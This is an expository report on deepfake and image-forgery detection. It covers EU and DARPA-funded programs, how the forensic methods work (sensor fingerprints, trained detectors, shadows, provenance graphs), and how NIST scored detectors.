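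AFP tried the detectors on an edited photograph in which someone had pasted the face of the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny onto a man giving a Nazi salute. One CERTH detector and one from Naples found the edit, but two other experimental methods did not. Some of the forensic tools also flagged genuine AFP photographs, including one from the Paris Olympics.

CERTH retrained WeVerify's deepfake video detector to find swapped faces and faces animated to follow another person's movements. It was not trained to find altered lip movements, and it missed a well-known deepfake of the actor Morgan Freeman, which a speaker at a fact-checking conference used to show the detector's limits. It also mistook blurred faces in the background of political rallies for fakes. In July 2025 it flagged two videos of a Palestinian journalist covered in blood after an attack on a café in Gaza. People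 online were accusing her of staging the scene, but nobody suspected a face swap. AFP's evaluators strongly advised the agency's fact-checking editor not to use the result as proof.

Detection was weakest for audio. In AFP's first test of Fraunhofer's speech detector, the tool fully detected four of ten fakes and partly detected two. A second version flagged 4 of 17 fakes and 4 of 10 genuine recordings, a larger share of the real voices than of the synthetic ones. These samples are too small for a precise rate, but AFP concluded that the tool was not ready for release. Fraunhofer traced some of the errors to its training material and fixed them. It also acknowledged that the detector performed much worse on real cases than on public benchmarks, but the tool's fact sheet, *Synthetic Speech Detection*, advertises that it helps journalists "accurately identify AI-generated speech".

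Seven journalists and media professionals had praised the explanations and the display of uncertainty in an early mock-up of this tool. The mock-up contained one short recording. The partners learned from such sessions how to present results clearly, but the sessions could not show whether the results were correct.

The text detector, from the Slovak institute KInIT, scored a suspicious Facebook post from the Philippines at 76 percent, in line with about a dozen other online detectors. This agreement is weak evidence, because detectors can share errors. The detector also checked text from a Russian website whose origin a fact-checker wanted to determine. It gave the text an overall score of 0 percent but highlighted several sentences as possibly machine-generated. The overall score and the highlighting came from separate analyses, and the plugin did not display the sentence score of 55 percent.

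At the end of the project, AFP surveyed 72 users of the plugin. They rated the tool that extracts still frames 4.44 out of 5, the detector for generated images about 3.4 and the deepfake video detector 3.22. Forty-seven said the still-frame tool was the most useful in their daily work.

### Parallel projects and what followed vera.ai

The Commission funded several consortia on disinformation at once. *An arms race over disinformation* (Docter-Loeb, 2026), an article in the EU's research magazine, describes two of them. AI4Media, a four-year project that began in 2020 and was coordinated by CERTH, built detection tools that DW and the Belgian broadcaster VRT tested. In AI4Trust, the Italian research center Fondazione Bruno Kessler and its partners built a system that monitors social media and news sites, picks out posts likely to be false and passes them to fact-checkers, whose verdicts are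 fed back to improve the system. Both projects overlapped with vera.ai rather than succeeding it.

When vera.ai ended in September 2025, its partners committed to maintaining their tools, but some still needed money to do so. The University of Sheffield planned to seek funding to maintain the Verification Assistant, the part of the plugin that guides users through a check. Ontotext, which runs the database of known fakes, hoped to expand it through further EU projects and commercial sales. The partners have continued to support and improve the tools since the project ended, according to CORDIS's *Boosting societal resilience with trustworthy AI tools*. Papadopoulos told Docter-Loeb that his team had to update its models continuously to detect newly generated images. The models therefore still need updates after a three-year grant ends.

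### National programs

European governments also pay for forensics directly. Italy funded two projects, FF4ALL and FUN-Media, through its COVID-19 recovery plan, which the EU largely financed. Politecnico di Milano, which had coordinated REWIND, took part in both through its Image and Sound Processing Lab. The lab studied generated images and video in FF4ALL and fake audio in FUN-Media, according to Politecnico di Milano's *Deepfakes*.

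France and Britain have used competitions. France's defense procurement agency and national research agency funded DEFALS, a challenge in detecting forged images. The British government has run deepfake detection challenges and is working on a common framework for evaluating detectors. These challenges resemble DARPA's approach more than EU grants do, because the organizer sets the problem and several teams work on it.

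### The European and American designs compared

DARPA set numerical targets for SemaFor before it chose contractors. In the EU's system, the Commission described the impact it wanted, and each consortium proposed its own measures of success. One of vera.ai's targets was to build more than ten new or improved AI components into the plugin and Truly Media, a verification platform for newsrooms. The partners had reached 12 after two years and 23 by the end of the project. Components counted regardless of their accuracy, so Fraunhofer's speech detector, which the partners added to Truly Media in 2025, could be included even though AFP considered it unfit for release. Individual detectors had their own targets in separate technical reports.

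AFP was stricter than SemaFor about false alarms when it decided what to release, because a newsroom that calls a genuine photograph fake damages its own reputation. It hesitated to release detectors with false alarm rates of 5 to 10 percent, which SemaFor's targets allowed. But vera.ai's image detectors all fell well short of SemaFor's final target of catching 90 percent of fakes at a 5 percent false alarm rate. The best caught 65 percent at that rate, although it was tested on different material from SemaFor's.

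The second difference is who ran the tests. In both DARPA programs, a separate evaluator tested all the teams' work. In vera.ai, AFP tested detectors that its partners had built and that it would offer in its own plugin. One of the two internal reviewers of the evaluation report was Luisa Verdoliva of Naples, whose group had built several of the detectors in it. The report still openly describes failures, including those of the Naples detectors, which makes it more credible than its authorship alone would suggest. Viginum provided an outside check, but only in the last months of the grant, after its staff had met the partners at conferences and asked to test the detectors. It tested only vera.ai's detectors, so its results can't be used to compare them with those of AI4Media or the American teams.

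Users were much more closely involved in the European projects than in DARPA's. AFP and DW belonged to the consortia and helped decide what the researchers built, and InVID's partners had a public tool after 18 months. DARPA scheduled MediFor's tests on operational data for about three years into the program. Working closely with users helped vera.ai's partners discover practical problems that a fixed test set could easily have missed, such as unfamiliar file formats and false alarms on press photographs. But the cases came from whatever fact-checkers were investigating at the time, so the partners could not use them to measure progress consistently from one cycle to the next.

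Some researchers worked in both systems. Verdoliva's group at Naples, for example, took part in both DARPA's programs and vera.ai. CORDIS lists several vera.ai publications that the group wrote with Koki Nagano of NVIDIA, a SemaFor contractor.

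## How the detection methods work

American and European teams used largely the same methods, which can be conveniently arranged by MediFor's three kinds of integrity (digital, physical and semantic). According to Verdoliva, most methods tested digital integrity by 2020 because forgers had become better at avoiding physical mistakes.

### Traces of cameras and editing software

Most camera sensors record only one color at each pixel, through a grid of red, green and blue filters. The camera calculates the other two colors from neighboring pixels, which leaves a faint repeating pattern across the picture. It then usually saves the picture as a JPEG, which compresses the image in small square blocks and leaves another faint pattern along their edges.

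Suppose a forger pastes a rifle into the photograph of a street protest. The patterns inside the pasted area usually don't line up with those around it, and a program can measure the patterns in each small area to find where they break. Ferrara, Bianchi and colleagues, whose work the EU's REWIND project supported, did this for the color pattern, and their program maps how likely tampering is at each point. The analyst needs only the suspect file. But in Verdoliva's examples, light compression or shrinking a picture to 90 percent of its size badly weakened the methods that rely on JPEG traces, and social networks routinely compress and shrink pictures.

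Programs that search for duplicated patches, as Popescu and Farid's did, handle such changes better. But they find only cloned objects and some kinds of filled-in background, so they would miss a rifle pasted in from another photograph.

### The sensor-noise fingerprint

The pixels of a sensor differ slightly in size and in the uniformity of their silicon, so some consistently register a little more light than others. These differences are unique to each sensor and stable over time. Fridrich and her group worked out much of the method for using them as a fingerprint with their Air Force grant of 2006 to 2008. It starts from a simple model of a photograph:

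I = I₀ + I₀K + noise

I is the recorded picture, I₀ is the picture a perfect sensor would have recorded, and K is the fingerprint, a small number for each pixel. If K is 0.01 at a pixel, that pixel is recorded 1 percent too bright. Because K multiplies the light, the fingerprint is strongest in bright areas and absent from black ones. It is also absent from overexposed areas where every pixel has reached its maximum value.

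The signal is very weak. Fridrich, in *Sensor Defects in Digital Image Forensic*, gives a typical strength for a plain gray picture that works out to about 0.7 of a brightness level, on a scale from 0 to 255. To find it, an analyst needs several photographs from the same camera. A program smooths each photograph with a noise filter and subtracts the smoothed version from the original. The remainder, called the residual W, contains the fingerprint, random noise and some leftover detail from the scene. The program then combines the residuals at each pixel, where the sums run over all the photographs:

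Estimate of K = Σ(W × I) / Σ(I²)

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100, 150 and 200 in three photographs, with residuals of 1.5, 0.5 and 2.5. The estimate is (150 + 75 + 500) / (10,000 + 22,500 + 40,000), or 0.01. The formula gives bright photographs more weight because the fingerprint is stronger in them. Random noise changes from one photograph to the next, so it largely cancels out as the analyst adds more photographs. As few as 20 ordinary photographs can be enough. About half as many can be enough if they show a bright, cloudy sky out of focus, because they contain almost no detail. Finally, the program subtracts the average of each row and column to remove repeating patterns that cameras of the same model share.

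To test whether the camera took a new picture, the program extracts the picture's residual and measures its correlation with the fingerprint, which is how closely the two patterns rise and fall together. It repeats the measurement with the fingerprint shifted to many other positions. To get a score, it squares the highest correlation and divides the result by the average square of the others. Analysts commonly declare a match when the score is above 60. *Sensor Fingerprints* (Kirchner, 2022) traces this threshold to a test that Fridrich's group ran under the Air Force grant, on more than a million images from about 6,900 cameras. In that test, the method matched 97.62 percent of pictures to the right camera, with 2.4 false alarms per 100,000 comparisons.

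The false alarm rate is low but much higher than the model predicts. If correlations at wrong positions follow a bell curve, as in Fridrich's error analysis, a score of 60 at any one position would occur by chance less than once in 100 trillion tries. Even a search over ten million positions would give a false match only about once in 20 million pictures, roughly 500 times less often than in the test. Most of the false matches therefore probably came from something outside the model, such as patterns that different cameras share.

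The same fingerprint can show where someone altered a picture. Lukáš and colleagues looked for the region that lacked the camera's noise, and later programs slide a small window, often 64 pixels wide, across the picture and measure how well the noise at each position correlates with the fingerprint. A pasted object, such as a rifle, lacks the right fingerprint no matter where it came from or how the forger inserted it. But the correlation is also low in dark or heavily textured areas of a genuine picture. Better programs therefore use the local brightness and texture to predict the correlation, and flag only areas where it should be high but is low. Small objects are still hard to find because a small window contains too few pixels for a reliable test.

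The method had practical uses early on. Fridrich and Miroslav Goljan helped a Scottish law enforcement agency with a child pornography case, the first in which the method was used in court. The FBI paid for a separate project to build software for investigators.

### Why phones weakened the fingerprint

The correlation test works only if each pixel in the picture still corresponds to the same pixel on the sensor. A program can correct for cropping or resizing by trying many positions and scales, but this takes time and makes a false match more likely. Modern phones make less predictable changes. They correct lens distortion, stabilize video by shifting each frame, and merge several exposures into one picture, shifting different parts by different amounts. Heavy compression and low resolution weaken the signal further. People can also suppress a fingerprint, for instance to protect a whistleblower,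 or copy one to incriminate someone else.

Phones can also add patterns to images. *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern* (Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Pérez-Miguélez, 2025) examines the iPhone's portrait mode, which blurs the background behind a person. Blurring removes natural noise, so the phone adds artificial noise to make the background look realistic. This noise comes from a base pattern that is the same on every phone of a given model and software version. A portrait can therefore match an iPhone that didn't take it.

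Researchers re-examined pictures from three iPhone 11 Pro owners whose photos had produced false matches in an earlier study. For one owner, the false matches occurred only with portrait-mode pictures. Raising the match threshold would not have solved the problem, because the artificial pattern correlates more strongly than the camera's real fingerprint. Leaving the blurred areas out of the comparison greatly reduced the false matches. Those areas could also mislead a program that looks for missing fingerprints, making an unaltered portrait look as if someone had replaced its background. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025) describes a different shared pattern that causes false matches on several Galaxy models.

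These discoveries made it unclear whether the real fingerprint survives in new phones at all. *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?* (Loison, Bammey and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 recent phones from Google, Samsung and Apple, using 20 photographs from each to estimate the fingerprint and another 20 to test it. It compared only phones of the same model and software version, which are the hardest to tell apart. The usual score threshold of 60 no longer separated right matches from wrong ones. On the iPhone 17 Pro Max, the scores for the right phone and for other phones were very similar.

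The solution was to subtract the picture's average score against other phones of the same kind. Suppose a picture scores 150 against a suspect's phone and an average of 140 against the others. The old test would match it to nearly all of them, but the new score is only 10. If the others averaged 40, the new score would be 110, which is much better evidence against the suspect. The change substantially improved accuracy, especially for Apple phones, so a real fingerprint probably does survive.

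The method is not yet ready for court. It requires fingerprints from other phones with the same software, and the groups in this test had only two to six phones. Because this allowed so few comparisons, Loison and colleagues measured performance at a 5 percent false alarm rate, which they call too high for forensic use. Two of the six authors work at the French defense ministry's AI agency, so governments are still interested in the technique, even though DARPA excluded it from SemaFor in 2019.

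### Learned fingerprints

Researchers at the University of Naples developed a fingerprint that does not require other photographs from the same camera. Their program, Noiseprint, is a neural network, which is software with many adjustable numbers that developers tune on examples. The researchers trained it on pairs of small image patches, adjusting it to produce similar patterns when both patches came from the same camera model and the same position in the frame, and different patterns otherwise. The network gradually learned to respond to traces of the camera's processing instead of the scene.

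An analyst can then give it a single suspect picture, and it produces a noise pattern the same size as the picture. A pasted area often stands out because its noise does not match its surroundings. Another step turns the pattern into a heat map. *An Overview of Recent Work in Media Forensics* (Bhagtani, Yadav and colleagues, 2022) shows two such maps for pictures from MediFor's test data.

Noiseprint identifies camera models, so it cannot distinguish between two phones of the same model, but the traces of a model are much stronger than those of a single sensor. The method also works on video, where it helped detect altered faces after training only on genuine recordings.

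DARPA probably paid for some of this work. A 2020 survey of the field by Verdoliva, one of Noiseprint's developers, acknowledges a Google award and an agreement with the Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA. It does not name the program, but the agreement's number dates from 2016 and the Air Force laboratory handled MediFor's contracts, which suggests the program was MediFor.

### Networks trained to recognize fakes

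The most common approach today is to train a neural network on many files labeled genuine or fake. The network scores each file, and the training software adjusts the network's parameters to match the scores to the labels as closely as possible. Nobody has to specify which traces matter. The image detectors that AFP and Viginum tested in vera.ai work this way.

Researchers often filter out the visible scene before giving a picture to the network, because the useful traces are in the fine noise. Networks usually accept only small images, and shrinking a large picture to fit destroys these traces. Many detectors therefore analyze small patches separately and combine the results, although this makes it harder to detect inconsistencies between distant parts of the picture.

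Some of the traces are well understood. Many generators build an image by repeatedly enlarging a small one, which leaves regular patterns that a program can find by breaking the picture down into its frequencies. Early generators also produced unusually few overexposed or underexposed pixels. Face-swapping programs often made a face at low resolution and stretched it to fit the head, which left it slightly distorted. They then had to blend the edge of the new face into the original picture. Detectors that look for this blending can work on several face-swapping programs because they do not depend on how each program generates the face.

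Networks have the greatest advantage over older methods on compressed files. Verdoliva reports these accuracies on one collection of deepfake videos:

| Type of detector | Uncompressed | Light compression | Heavy compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces chosen by experts | 99.0% | 77.1% | 65.6% |
| Deep network | 99.3% | 90.2% | 81.0% |
| Very deep network | 99.6% | 98.9% | 94.3% |

The training and test videos came from the same collection, which makes the task much easier than it would be in practice. An earlier generation of trained detectors reached about 94 percent accuracy in a 2013 public challenge, but such detectors sometimes did little better than guessing on unrelated pictures.

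A detector can score well without learning anything about forgery. In CASIA v2, a popular set of training images, the forged pictures had lighter JPEG compression than the genuine ones, so a network can score well on it by recognizing the compression. Its developers may not notice, since it is hard to determine why a network gave an image a particular score. That difficulty is also a problem in court, where a judge may want to know the reasons for a conclusion.

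Trained detectors can also be deliberately misled. In one experiment that Verdoliva describes, faint noise designed to mislead a detector reduced its accuracy on uncompressed videos from 99.9 to 52.2 percent, close to guessing. Heavy compression destroyed part of this noise, and accuracy on heavily compressed videos fell only from 87.8 to 80.3 percent.

An alternative is to train a program only on genuine files and have it flag anything unusual. Such a program needs no examples of the latest fakes, but it can raise false alarms over harmless edits, since people brighten and resize photographs all the time. Looking for one area that differs from the rest of the picture avoids some of these false alarms, because brightening usually affects the whole picture. *Deepfake Media Forensics* (Amerini, Barni and colleagues, 2024), written by members of the Italian-funded project FF4ALL, describes two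 newer approaches. Some detectors can decline to give a verdict on a file unlike anything in their training data, and others are continually retrained on new kinds of fakes.

### Shadows, reflections and heartbeats

Physical checks use facts about the world that hold for any camera. In a photograph lit only by the sun, for example, an analyst can draw a line from a point on a shadow through the point on the object that cast it. All such lines in the picture must meet at one point or run parallel. If the forger of the protest photograph had pasted in the whole man and his shadow, the line from his shadow would probably miss the point where the others meet.

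Reflections in the eyes allow a similar check on portraits. When someone looks straight at a camera, both eyes face nearly the same scene, so a window or lamp should produce a bright spot of about the same shape and position in each. Early face generators often produced mismatched spots because nothing in their design made the reflections consistent. Bhagtani and colleagues describe a detector that compares these spots.

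A program can find both irises, mark the bright spot in each, and lay one spot over the other. If the left spot covers 40 pixels, the right covers 50, and they share 30, their combined area is 40 + 50 − 30, or 60 pixels, and the overlap score is 30/60, or 0.5. Scores range from 0 for spots that don't overlap to 1 for identical spots. The program flags the portrait if its score falls below a threshold set on genuine photographs.

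Unlike most digital methods, this one produces evidence that anyone can check by looking. But it needs a sharp, well-lit portrait of a person facing the camera. A lamp close to the face can produce different reflections in a real person's two eyes, which would cause a false alarm. Bhagtani and colleagues mention a related check on pupil shape and show faces with mismatched pupils and eye colors from two generators, one of them a diffusion model.

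Detection programs can also examine the people in a video. Each heartbeat slightly changes the color of the skin, and a program can check whether these changes are consistent across the face and over time. Other programs measure how often a person blinks or check whether the face and head point in the same direction.

Resizing and compression leave visible mistakes mostly intact, so checks for them have an advantage over methods that rely on faint noise. But Verdoliva noted that fakes with visible mistakes are also the least dangerous, since people can spot many of them unaided. She expected the next generators to correct such mistakes.

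### Meaning and context

Semantic checks compare a file with something else, such as its caption, its soundtrack or other records of the same event. This is the only way to expose a false caption on a genuine photograph, because the pixels are unaltered. In SemaFor's invented news story about a violent protest, the article described a rainy day, which contradicted a speaker's mention of beautiful weather.

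A program that checks a picture against its caption must first extract comparable claims from both. It might identify the place and the weather in the picture, find the place and date in the text, and look for conflicts. It can then list the contradictions, which an analyst can verify more easily than a score. Mistakes in reading either source produce false contradictions, and a careful forger can write a caption that fits the picture.

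For video, programs compare the picture with the sound. Some check whether a speaker's facial movements match the words, while others compare the emotion in the voice with the emotion on the face. A forger who changes only the voice may leave a mismatch that an audio or video detector alone would miss. Amerini and colleagues report that analyzing sound and picture together improves detection, but that researchers urgently need more test material in which both are fake.

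A more specialized method models how one public figure moves and speaks. The developers collect many hours of genuine video of a president, for example. A program tracks her head and facial muscles and calculates which movements tend to occur together. She might usually raise her head when she smiles. The program then checks how well the combinations in a suspect video match those in the genuine video.

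In a typical face swap, software puts a president's face on an actor, so the result looks like the president but moves like the actor. If software instead changes the mouth and expression in a genuine speech, the head still moves to the original words, which can also break the president's usual combinations of expression and head movement. To evade this method, a forger would have to reproduce those habits as well as the president's appearance.

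This approach needs a large and varied set of videos for each person, so it can protect a president but not most private citizens. A person may also behave differently in an interview than at a rally. Even so, Barni and colleagues count such personal traits among the more promising clues, because the traits survive changes to a file better than faint noise does.

### Combining the scores

Each of these methods detects only some kinds of fakes, which is why both DARPA programs paid teams to combine them. The simplest way is to average the scores, but this can be misleading. A detector that looks for duplicated patches will give a low score to a picture into which someone has pasted a rifle from another photograph. That low score is not evidence that the picture is genuine, but it still pulls down the average.

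Dempster–Shafer theory avoids this by letting each detector divide its support among "fake", "genuine" and "don't know". Suppose a noise detector gives 0.6 to "fake", a shadow detector gives it 0.5, and both assign the rest to "don't know". Multiplying the two "don't know" values (0.4 × 0.5) leaves 0.2 on "don't know", so the combined support for "fake" is 0.8. Adding a duplicate-patch detector that assigns all its support to "don't know" doesn't change this result. According to Verdoliva, this approach performed better in experiments than any single tool, and better than fusion by machine learning when the training data did not resemble the test data.

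The calculation assumes that the detectors provide independent evidence, and they often do not. Bhagtani and colleagues describe a system that combines five detectors, four of which rely on JPEG compression. If a social network compresses the picture again, all four may fail together. The number of detectors that agree therefore matters less than how different their evidence is.

Detectors sometimes disagree because they have found different edits. Verdoliva analyzed a picture of Emma González, an American activist, that had been doctored to show her tearing up the US Constitution. A trained network marked the altered document, and another program found that the forger had duplicated some of the text inside it. A human expert can easily see that both are right, but it is difficult to write general rules that let a program determine this.

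### Provenance graphs

A provenance graph shows which images were made from which others. It developed out of work in the early 2010s that Barni and colleagues call multimedia phylogeny, by analogy with biological family trees. Building these graphs became one of the tasks in MediFor's evaluations.

A program searches a large collection of images for any that share all or part of a suspect picture's content, then compares the matches in pairs to work out how they are related. For the protest photograph, it might find the original crowd scene, a picture of a rifle from a shop's website, and a smaller copy of the forgery. The graph would have arrows from the crowd and the rifle to the forgery, and from the forgery to the smaller copy.

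The direction of an arrow depends on what each change destroys. Cropping removes parts of a picture and repeated compression removes detail, so the more complete version is usually the earlier one. This is not always enough to identify the original. Three versions of a video of the Greek politician Yanis Varoufakis appeared online that differed in whether he raised his middle finger. A program that Verdoliva describes found that someone had made one version by copying and reversing a sequence from another, but it could not determine which of the remaining two was genuine because the area that differed was too small.

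The graph also depends on the collection. If the original crowd scene is missing, the program cannot draw the arrow that would expose the forgery. Traces left by social networks can help fill in the history, because each network processes uploads in its own way. Amerini and colleagues report that programs can use these traces to reconstruct where a file has been and look for a version closer to the original.

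### Attribution to a generator

Image generators leave fingerprints in their images, much as cameras do. Researchers can take many images from one generator, extract the noise from each, and average the noise until a common pattern remains. They can then test whether a new image contains the pattern, or train a network to sort images by the generator that made them.

Anyone who has a copy of the generator can use a more direct test. Many generators turn a list of random numbers into an image. A program can search for the list that comes closest to reproducing the suspect image, and an almost perfect match is strong evidence that this generator made the original. Outsiders cannot run this test on a generator that its owner keeps private.

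A trained network can distinguish even between versions of the same generator design. Amerini and colleagues describe an experiment with 100 versions of the image generator StyleGAN2-ADA that had the same structure but different internal numbers. The researchers trained a network to place images from the same version close together and images from different versions far apart, and it identified individual versions with what Amerini and colleagues call excellent results. They compare telling generator designs apart to recognizing a camera model, while telling versions apart is closer to identifying a single camera.

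Unless such a network can answer "none of these", it will assign an image from a new generator to the generator in its training data whose images look most similar. Compression weakens the fingerprints, and a forger may remove them or add traces of a real camera. SemaFor defined attribution as identifying the person or organization a file came from, but even a correct answer from the network identifies only the generator, which thousands of people may use.

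## How the programs tested detectors, and what the tests showed

To score a detector, an evaluator has to know which files are fake and how each was altered. Working this out afterwards is "nearly impossible", according to Fiscus and colleagues, who ran MediFor's tests at NIST. The people who made the fakes therefore had to keep records as they worked.

### A record of every edit

PAR Government Systems, which produced MediFor's fakes, worked with NIST to develop a program called the Journaling Tool. An editor starts with a genuine picture of known origin and changes it in Photoshop or similar software. The tool helps the editor log the steps, methods and software used, and does some of this automatically (Robertson, Guan and colleagues, *Manipulation Data Collection and Annotation Tool for Media Forensics*). The resulting journal is a provenance graph with a map of the pixels that each edit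 changed. Journals also record the settings of special filters, such as those that imitate an upload to a social network (Guan, Kozak and colleagues, *MFC Datasets*, 2019).

Editing by hand is slow and expensive, so PAR and NIST automated part of the work. One program took a finished journal and added variations, for example by saving the same fake at six levels of compression. Another produced entire journals without a human editor. Lee, Yates and colleagues (2020) report in *2018 Media Forensics Challenges (MFC18)* that 30 percent of the material in the 2018 image test was made by hand, 31 percent came from extended journals, and 39 percent came from automatic journals. Some detectors did better on the handmade fakes and others on the automatic ones, so a different mix would have changed parts of the ranking, although the best detector led on all three kinds.

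| Test | Images | Image journals | Videos | Video journals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 4,000 | 406 | 360 | 47 |
| 2018 | 17,000 | 758 | 1,000 | 114 |
| 2019 | 16,000 | 1,383 | 1,500 | 163 |
| 2020 | 20,000 | 2,536 | 2,500 | 217 |

The tests were less precise than they would have been with the same number of unrelated images. The 3,265 fake images in the 2018 test came from at most 758 journals, an average of more than four per journal. Fakes from one journal share a scene and often several edits, so a detector that misses one will probably miss the others.

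Even 20,000 images could not cover all the ways to edit a picture. NIST counted about 70 editing operations. Testing each one at two strengths, with 125 examples at each strength, would take 70 × 2 × 125, or 17,500 images. But the 2019 journals typically recorded sequences of about four edits, and covering every sequence of four operations would take 70⁴ × 2 × 125, or about six billion images.

NIST also tested detectors on parts of the problem. In "selective scoring", it kept only the fakes that contained a certain edit, such as cropping, and compared them with all the genuine files. This was easy to do, but most of those fakes also contained other edits, so a good score might have had little to do with the cropping. For a few questions, NIST built separate test sets, including one with the same fakes under seven compression conditions.

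### Six tasks

NIST measured more than a detector's score on a single file. The table gives the best result for each task in two of the four years. Figures are AUCs unless marked otherwise.

| Task | Question | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation detection and localization | Did someone edit this file, and where? | Images 0.83, video 0.59 | Images 0.81, video 0.92 |
| Splice detection and localization | Does one picture contain part of another? | 0.77 | 0.60 |
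| Event verification | Does this picture come from the claimed event? | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Camera verification | Did this camera take this picture? | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Provenance filtering | Which pictures in a large collection are related to this one? | Found 90% of them in its top 300 | – |
| Provenance graph building | Which picture came from which? | Overlap 0.57 | – |

NIST scored a program's provenance graph by counting the pictures and arrows it shared with the true graph, doubling that count, and dividing by the total number of pictures and arrows in both graphs. Suppose the true graph has four pictures and three arrows, and the program's has five pictures and four arrows. If they share three pictures and two arrows, the overlap is 2 × 5 / 16, or about 0.63.

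In a take-home test, teams downloaded the files and ran their detectors on them. In a held-out test, teams submitted their detectors in software containers, and the evaluators ran them on files the teams had never seen. The held-out test is stricter because a team that has the files can adjust its detector to them, even without the answers.

NIST set aside two of the three parts of its 2018 test data for held-out testing, but the results Lee and colleagues published come only from the take-home part. They also ranked each team by its best submission, which favors lucky attempts when a team submits many times on the same files. One team made 27 submissions for image detection alone. The main 2020 results also come from data that NIST classed as open, although Data Machines ran some of the detectors for NIST. All these figures may therefore overstate how well the detectors would do on new files.

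### Letting detectors opt out

Many forensic methods work only on certain files. A program that checks whether light falls consistently on faces has nothing to measure in a landscape. NIST therefore let detectors "opt out" of files they weren't built for, and scored them in two ways. Full scoring covered every file, and detectors had to submit scores even for files they had opted out of. Opt-in scoring covered only the files a detector had accepted, and NIST reported it with the trial response rate, the share of files accepted. Guan and Fiscus (2020) said in *Media Forensics Challenge Evaluation Overview Talk* that the aim was to avoid penalizing systems for declining to respond, and suggested the same approach for testing autonomous systems.

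Suppose a detector that examines the lighting on faces is tested on 1,000 fakes and 1,000 genuine pictures, and 400 of each show faces. Among the pictures with faces, it catches 80 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of the genuine pictures. On the rest, it does no better than chance, flagging 5 percent of both fakes and genuine pictures. Its developers could also restrict it to 100 fakes and 100 genuine pictures with large, sharp faces, where it works best.

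| Pictures answered | Response rate | Fakes caught | Genuine pictures flagged | Detection rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 100% | 350 | 50 | 35% | 65% |
| 800 with faces | 40% | 320 | 20 | 80% | 87.5% |
| 200 with large, sharp faces | 10% | 95 | 5 | 95% | 95% |

The detector and its false alarm rate are the same in every row. As the response rate falls, accuracy rises from 65 to 95 percent, but the number of fakes the detector catches drops from 350 to 95 out of 1,000. Someone who saw only the accuracy would therefore pick the setting that catches the fewest fakes. The full score alone would lead them to reject a tool that works well on faces.

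The 2020 results show the same trade-off. The detector with the highest opt-in AUC for images, 0.855, answered 63 percent of the files and caught 47 percent of the fakes among them at a 5 percent false alarm rate. If fakes were equally common in the files it skipped, it caught about 30 percent of all fakes. A detector from the same team, which NIST scored on every file, caught 44 percent. On fakes that had been through social media, a Kitware detector reached 77 percent but answered only 27 percent of the files.

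Letting detectors opt out of scoring some videos did not always improve their results. The best video detector gave scores for 68 percent of the videos, and its AUC and detection rate on those were almost the same as on the full set, so the videos it skipped were apparently no harder for it than the others.

### The main results

Of the 25 teams that took part in 2018, 17 entered image detection. The best detector had an AUC of 0.83 and caught 47 percent of fakes at a 5 percent false alarm rate. The second-best had an AUC of 0.75 and caught 28 percent, and the weakest did slightly worse than guessing, with an AUC of 0.47.

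For 2020, Fiscus and Guan reported a best image AUC of 0.8, from a detector that caught 44 percent of fakes at a 5 percent false alarm rate (more exactly, 0.81 and 43.6 percent). The best video AUC they reported was 0.92, from a detector that caught 27 percent of fakes at the same false alarm rate. A joint team from Purdue University and Politecnico di Milano built both detectors. Another team, Mayachitra, had a marginally higher image AUC of 0.814.

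The video detector with an AUC of 0.92 missed almost three-quarters of the fakes. Both results are possible because the AUC averages the detection rate over all false alarm rates from 0 to 100 percent, and rates below 5 percent make up only a twentieth of that range. Suppose a detector catches 27 percent of fakes at 5 percent false alarms, 96 percent at 10 percent, and all of them at 100 percent. Joining these points with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.92. Most of the area under that curve comes from false alarm rates that no newsroom or police force could accept.

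A curve like this can arise when a detector gives very high scores to a small group of genuine files. The user then has to set the threshold above those scores to keep false alarms low, and most of the fakes fall below it too. Fiscus and colleagues do not report whether this happened with the video detector.

The choice between the two measures can change which detector does better. On images blurred all over, a detector from Honeywell's team had the highest AUC, 0.802, but caught only 19 percent of fakes at a 5 percent false alarm rate. One from Mayachitra had a lower AUC, 0.771, but caught 29 percent at the same false alarm rate.

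Video detectors did far better when they could also read the file's header, which records how a device or program saved the file. With header access, a detector from the UNIFI team reached an AUC of 0.987 and caught 94 percent of fakes. Header data is more useful when an investigator has the original file than when the video comes from a social network, which usually writes a new header. A forger can also copy some header data from a genuine file into a fake.

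Detectors were much worse at showing where an edit was. NIST scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect map and 0 for one unrelated to the truth. In NIST's own example, four of 16 parts of a video are edited. A program marks six parts, including two of the edited ones, and so has 2 correct marks, 4 false ones, 2 misses and 8 parts correctly left alone:

(2 × 8 − 4 × 2) / √(6 × 4 × 12 × 10) ≈ 0.15

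A version of Noiseprint had the best image result in 2020, at 0.247. The best of seven teams at finding edited stretches of video scored 0.003 when NIST counted all 117 videos in the set. Several teams could rank whole videos by how suspicious they were, but none could reliably show which part had been changed.

The edits that were easiest to detect were not the most harmful ones either. NIST ranked 24 operations by how well the teams detected images containing them. Changes in exposure and hue were the easiest to detect, while pasting in part of another picture, cropping and adding artificial shadows were the hardest. Most of these images contained several edits, so the ranking is only a rough guide, but it suggests that detectors may miss forgeries like the protest photograph, where the forger pasted in a rifle.

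### Why one detector scored 0.81 and 0.97

Fiscus and Guan report that one detector had an AUC of 0.81 on all the fakes and 0.97 on those that had gone through "social media laundering", the processing that a social network applies to an upload. This is surprising because compression by social networks usually destroys the traces that detectors need.

The comparison group probably explains this. NIST compared the laundered fakes with genuine files of known origin, which had not gone through the same processing. A detector could separate the two groups by recognizing the extra compression, without finding any trace of the edit.

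NIST's compression study supports this explanation. On average, the detectors did best on the most heavily compressed fakes and worst on those that had only the original's header data copied in. The best Purdue–Milan image detector also had "qmatrix" in its name, which probably refers to the quantization matrix, the table that determines how strongly a JPEG is compressed. The same weakness affected CASIA v2, the training set whose forged and genuine pictures were compressed differently.

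This shortcut would not help a journalist who downloads pictures from a social network, because the network has compressed the genuine pictures too. NIST was aware of the general problem, and in some of its special studies it tested how detectors responded to files that had gone through only one operation, such as a simulated upload.

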